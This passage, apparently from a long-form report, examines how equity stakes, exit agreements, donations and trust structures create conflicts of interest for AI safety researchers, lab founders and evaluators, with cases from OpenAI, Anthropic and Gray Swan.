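The sum is small beside the federal budget, and an official who tests models may never think about it. Pressure would more likely come from politicians who had presented the stake as a success and did not want its value to fall. Anthropic and Google might also doubt that they were being treated the same as a company in which the government held shares. The government already has a financial interest of this kind in Nvidia. According to the Revolving Door Project, Nvidia agreed to give the Treasury 25 per cent of its revenue from selling one type of AI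 chip in China, as a condition of its export licences. Officials who decide on those licences therefore also affect the government's income, although as of July 2026 China had blocked its companies from buying the chips.

The government could limit the problem by putting its shares, without voting rights, in a separate fund and keeping the fund's managers away from the people who test models. Universities tried something similar by separating their investments from their professors' research. The government's separation would work only if the testers were independent of the officials who wanted the shares to rise. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

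## AI safety researchers paid in company shares

Collin Burns had Anthropic shares to give up because frontier labs pay their researchers partly in equity, including those who investigate whether the company's models are dangerous. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) estimated that the company's 5,300 employees held $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each. At least 400 of Anthropic's early hires have $100 million or more, compared with about $140 million in today's money for Herbert Boyer's stake in Genentech near the end of 1980.

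Those early hires pull the average up. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million. Many therefore have much less than $44 million. None of these figures separates safety researchers from engineers or sales staff.

### How staff get shares and sell them

Much of the equity held by Anthropic's staff was in options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The staff held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91 a share, and about 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, an average option was worth $80.09, so 100,000 of them were worth about $8 million.

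Employees earn their equity gradually, which companies call vesting. Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the standard start-up arrangement, in which shares vest over four years, with none vesting until the end of the first. Someone granted 48,000 shares would typically get 12,000 after twelve months and 1,000 a month after that, but nothing if they left after eleven months. Anthropic's waiting period is six months, and OpenAI has dropped its own.

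Staff at an unlisted company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale before they can sell their shares. In 2024 OpenAI let about 400 current and former employees sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get…*). *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) describes the next sale. In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares itself, according to a Chinese financial news report (金融界, 2026, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*).

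| OpenAI staff sale | Total | Company valuation | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $1.5 billion | Not given ($210 a share) | About 400 eligible, up to $10 million each |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | More than 600, about 75 of whom reached the $30 million limit |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Current and former staff |

The roughly 75 people who reached the limit in October 2025 took about a third of the money. New grants keep adding to staff's holdings. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, called that average the highest for any technology start-up in history.

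In April 2026, Anthropic let employees sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion. They sold less than investors had reportedly offered to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price after the company went public. The public offering did value Anthropic at more than four times as much, but waiting also kept more of the employees' wealth tied to the company.

When the company went public, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day and another 35 per cent after it reported its 2026 earnings. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. A safety researcher who wanted to divest completely in November, for example before advising a government, could not have done so by selling.

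### What honest testimony could cost

Suppose a researcher with $10 million of vested Anthropic shares tells a legislature that labs should pause training more capable models. If the legislature required the pause and the share price fell by a tenth, the researcher would lose $1 million. But one witness rarely decides whether a law passes. If the testimony made the pause one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would be $10,000, which is small for someone with $10 million.

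A researcher who resigns or loses their job over a public statement normally loses all their unvested shares, whatever happens to the share price. An employee might therefore worry more about how a manager will react to a statement than about how investors will. This gives a lab influence that Genentech never had over Boyer, who owned his shares outright as a founder.

It is also unclear whether a warning raises or lowers the share price. Saying that a model could help to destroy humanity might raise it by making the model seem powerful, and strict rules might hurt small competitors more than Anthropic. When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 to warn about AI, he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He evidently expected people to suspect that talk of extinction increased the company's value.

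### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI provides the clearest evidence that a lab used equity to control what its researchers said. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or tell anyone that the promise existed. Staff who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its share sales, which would have left them with equity they could not easily sell.

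Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, which put at risk equity worth about $1.7 million, by his estimate around 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, except where it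 had made the same promise to them.

Altman said OpenAI had never used the power, but the threat alone may have kept people quiet. The secrecy clause makes this effect hard to measure, because people who had signed could not explain their silence. Nobody knows how many of them had a serious safety concern to report. Still, OpenAI put the connection between equity and silence in a contract, whereas historians of the recombinant DNA debate have to guess whether shares influenced Paul Berg or David Baltimore.

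### Protections for people who speak up

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop holding staff to promises not to criticise the labs over safety, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts.

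The following month Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that Anthropic had put promises similar to OpenAI's in some severance agreements. He said that Anthropic was removing them from its standard contracts, that people who had signed one could say so, and that the company would not enforce the promise against anyone who raised a safety concern.

California went further with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the most serious risks and who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers nationally.

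The California law is much less help to a researcher who wants to warn the public, because it protects reports to officials and managers but not posts on social media. It also does not compensate people for the unvested shares they lose when they resign on principle.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon worked on training new models at Anthropic, not on a safety team, and had been there for four months when he announced his resignation on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. If the grant vested evenly over four years, he would have received an eighth of it at six months.

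He still owned equity in OpenAI. Under the terms OpenAI used until 2024, he might have risked losing it by criticising the company in public, so his case suggests that dropping those terms made a practical difference. Although his stake could also give him a motive to damage a competitor, that seems unlikely to explain his criticism. He condemned both companies and later joined a protest demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, which would restrict OpenAI too.

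The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Two months later the company went public at a valuation more than 50 per cent above the $965 billion at which it had raised money in May (Anthropic, 2026). Hubinger's warning did not ruin the offering, though strong demand for Anthropic's products could have hidden a small effect. The size of his stake is not public.

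Hubinger's example gives reason to doubt that equity keeps people silent. So does the statement signed in May 2023 by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI's workers have also been willing to oppose their leaders. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that the workers' political donations lined up with the side supported by Anthropic, a direct competitor.

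But most of these warnings are about AI in general, and OpenAI's exit agreements allowed people to say that AI might kill everyone but not to criticise OpenAI. A researcher can sincerely warn about superintelligence and still keep quiet about a test that their employer skipped. Hubinger went further than most by saying that Anthropic had no plan, although he also praised its efforts.

Harsher criticism of particular companies tends to come from outside them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Adler had co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Anthropic replied that it was still trying to get AI companies to compete on safety.

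Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks. This is weaker evidence of candour than Hubinger's post, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the October draft mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

The timing of a warning might be better evidence of the influence of shares than its strength. Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. Vesting might therefore delay criticism without preventing it, although people who have worked somewhere for years also know more about its problems. A better test would compare what the same people said before and after selling their shares. OpenAI's October 2025 share sale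 would suit this test because more than 600 people sold at about the same time, but a researcher would need to know who they were.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Equity can also give a safety researcher a reason to want stricter rules. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose political arm sponsored the California bill SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety and security of AI models. Critics pointed out that the bill could create customers for his company.

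Nobody showed that Gray Swan would have won any of this auditing work, but Hendrycks still had a conflict of interest. In July 2024 he announced that he would give up his stake to show that money was not his motive, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. He kept supporting the bill until the governor vetoed it that September.

He kept supporting the bill after giving up his shares, which is mild evidence that they had not shaped his position. The evidence would be stronger if he had been free to change his mind, but dropping his support then would have looked like an admission that the shares had influenced him. Gray Swan was also a new company, so although its shares might have become very valuable, giving them up cost him much less at the time than selling would cost a founder of Anthropic.

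### Trustees without shares

Anthropic tried to give some power over the company to people with no financial stake in it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which trustees hold a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets them elect a growing number of the company's directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elected four of the seven directors by the time of the public offering.

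Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, calls for "financially disinterested trustees", who may not directly hold company stock. When it announced the economist Ben Bernanke as a trustee, Anthropic said that trustees do not share in its profits either. These rules are stricter than those of most of the universities and agencies in the biotechnology cases. The word "directly" leaves room for trustees to hold an index fund that owns some Anthropic stock, which seems reasonable. If Anthropic made up 1 per cent of a fund, a trustee with $500,000 in it would have a stake of only $5,000.

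The greater weakness is that other people can overrule the trustees. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can override the trust. The ban on stock protects the trustees' judgment, but it doesn't stop the people with the largest stakes in Anthropic from overruling them. Having to do so openly might discourage those shareholders.

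The trustees also choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. This keeps investors from replacing a trustee they dislike, but it also keeps any outsider from voting the trustees out if they became too friendly with management.

### Do pledged shares still create a conflict?

Each of Anthropic's founders has a stake of about $19.9 billion and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of it. Together they have promised about $112 billion at the offering price. A founder who keeps this promise will have about $4 billion left. If a safety rule cut the share price by a tenth, that founder would have about $400 million less to keep and $1.6 billion less to give to charity.

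The personal part is an ordinary but very large conflict of interest. The effect of the pledged part is less clear. The founders will not spend it on themselves, so greed is a less convincing explanation for anything they do to protect it. But a founder who believes that $1.6 billion would save many thousands of lives has a strong reason to want the share price to stay high, and may feel less guilty about acting on it. Under section 208, a federal ethics law, officials must also count the financial interests of any organisation they serve as a director or trustee, even a charity.

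A founder who wants to use money from company shares to reduce the risk from AI would defeat the purpose by taking more of that risk to earn it. The argument is weaker for money meant for global health or animal welfare, because a higher share price would pay for more work on those causes.

The founders also still own the shares they have pledged until they transfer them, and can decide when to give them and to whom. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, went further. A spokesperson said that in 2025 they moved their whole stake into a non-profit organisation to avoid profiting personally. They did not name the organisation, so outsiders cannot easily check who controls the shares or which groups will benefit from them.

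Giving away shares will not reduce the founders' control of Anthropic, because their 50.1 per cent of the vote comes from the special share, which has no financial value. After giving away 80 per cent of their equity, they would have the same votes and much less money at stake, which may be a better combination than most founders offer.

### Safety groups that depend on Anthropic's share price

Moskovitz and Tuna also founded Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. Anthropic's employees are now likely to become large donors too. The company matches their gifts of equity with its own shares. It also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offering valuation, into a public benefit fund.

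Suppose an Anthropic employee gives $1 million of shares to a small group that tests AI models. If the group keeps the shares, it will lose money whenever it publishes a finding that lowers their price. It can avoid this by selling them immediately, but it will probably hope for another gift the next year. Drug companies have a similar relationship with patient groups whose members sit on the Food and Drug Administration's committees.

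The comparison with drug companies is limited because the donors are employees, not the company. They may want a safety group to be tough on Anthropic, and may fund work that the company would never pay for. Refusing all such money could leave a group dependent on one or two foundations, which would also threaten its independence. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists, whose movement tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But even a thousand donors provide less diverse funding if they all got rich from Anthropic, since a fall in its share price would hurt them all at once.

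A safety group could sell donated shares as soon as it receives them and publish how much of its income comes from the staff of each lab. Gifts through donor-advised funds, which Anthropic encourages its staff to use, make publishing these figures harder because donors can give anonymously.

### Rules for outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though labs have given it free access to models and computing credits. This policy avoids the most obvious conflict, in which an auditor's income depends on pleasing the company it audits. But METR still needs the labs' cooperation to see new models before release, and a lab that disliked one report could be less helpful with the next.

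The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff must follow civil service rules. Civil servants must tell their department about any shares that they or their close family hold if their official position could help them raise the shares' value, and they must follow the department's instructions on whether to keep them. An evaluator who arrived from Anthropic with $5 million of its stock would have to report it, and the institute could make the evaluator sell the stock or switch to other work. The public would not normally see the report.

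METR's refusal of payment and the civil service rules deal with different problems. An organisation can turn down a lab's money while its staff own shares in that lab, and a government can make every evaluator sell their shares while its ministers seek investment from the same company. A careful evaluating organisation would need a policy on both its own financial ties to labs and those of its staff.

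### What AI conferences disclose, and what researchers have counted

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which vary in how much financial disclosure they require. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, has required authors to declare a paper's funding and any related outside financial interests. ICML and ICLR, the other two leading machine learning conferences, use information about conflicts mostly to stop people from reviewing papers by their colleagues and collaborators.

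Readers can guess that an author at Anthropic owns Anthropic equity, because the company's name is at the top of the paper. They are more likely to be misled about former employees. A professor who left OpenAI in 2023 and still has $5 million of its equity would normally list only a university affiliation. Federal rules would require the professor to disclose the stake if they had an NIH grant for related work, but the rules do not cover research that an AI lab funds.

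The available studies count company affiliations and funding, which are easier to find than shareholdings. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that 38 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry author in 2020, up from 22 per cent in 2000. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies.

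Neither study shows who owned shares, and nor do the early surveys of biologists. Krimsky could at least search company records for directors and scientific advisers. No public register names the former employees who still hold shares in a private AI lab, so a similar study of AI safety researchers would have to rely on asking the researchers themselves.
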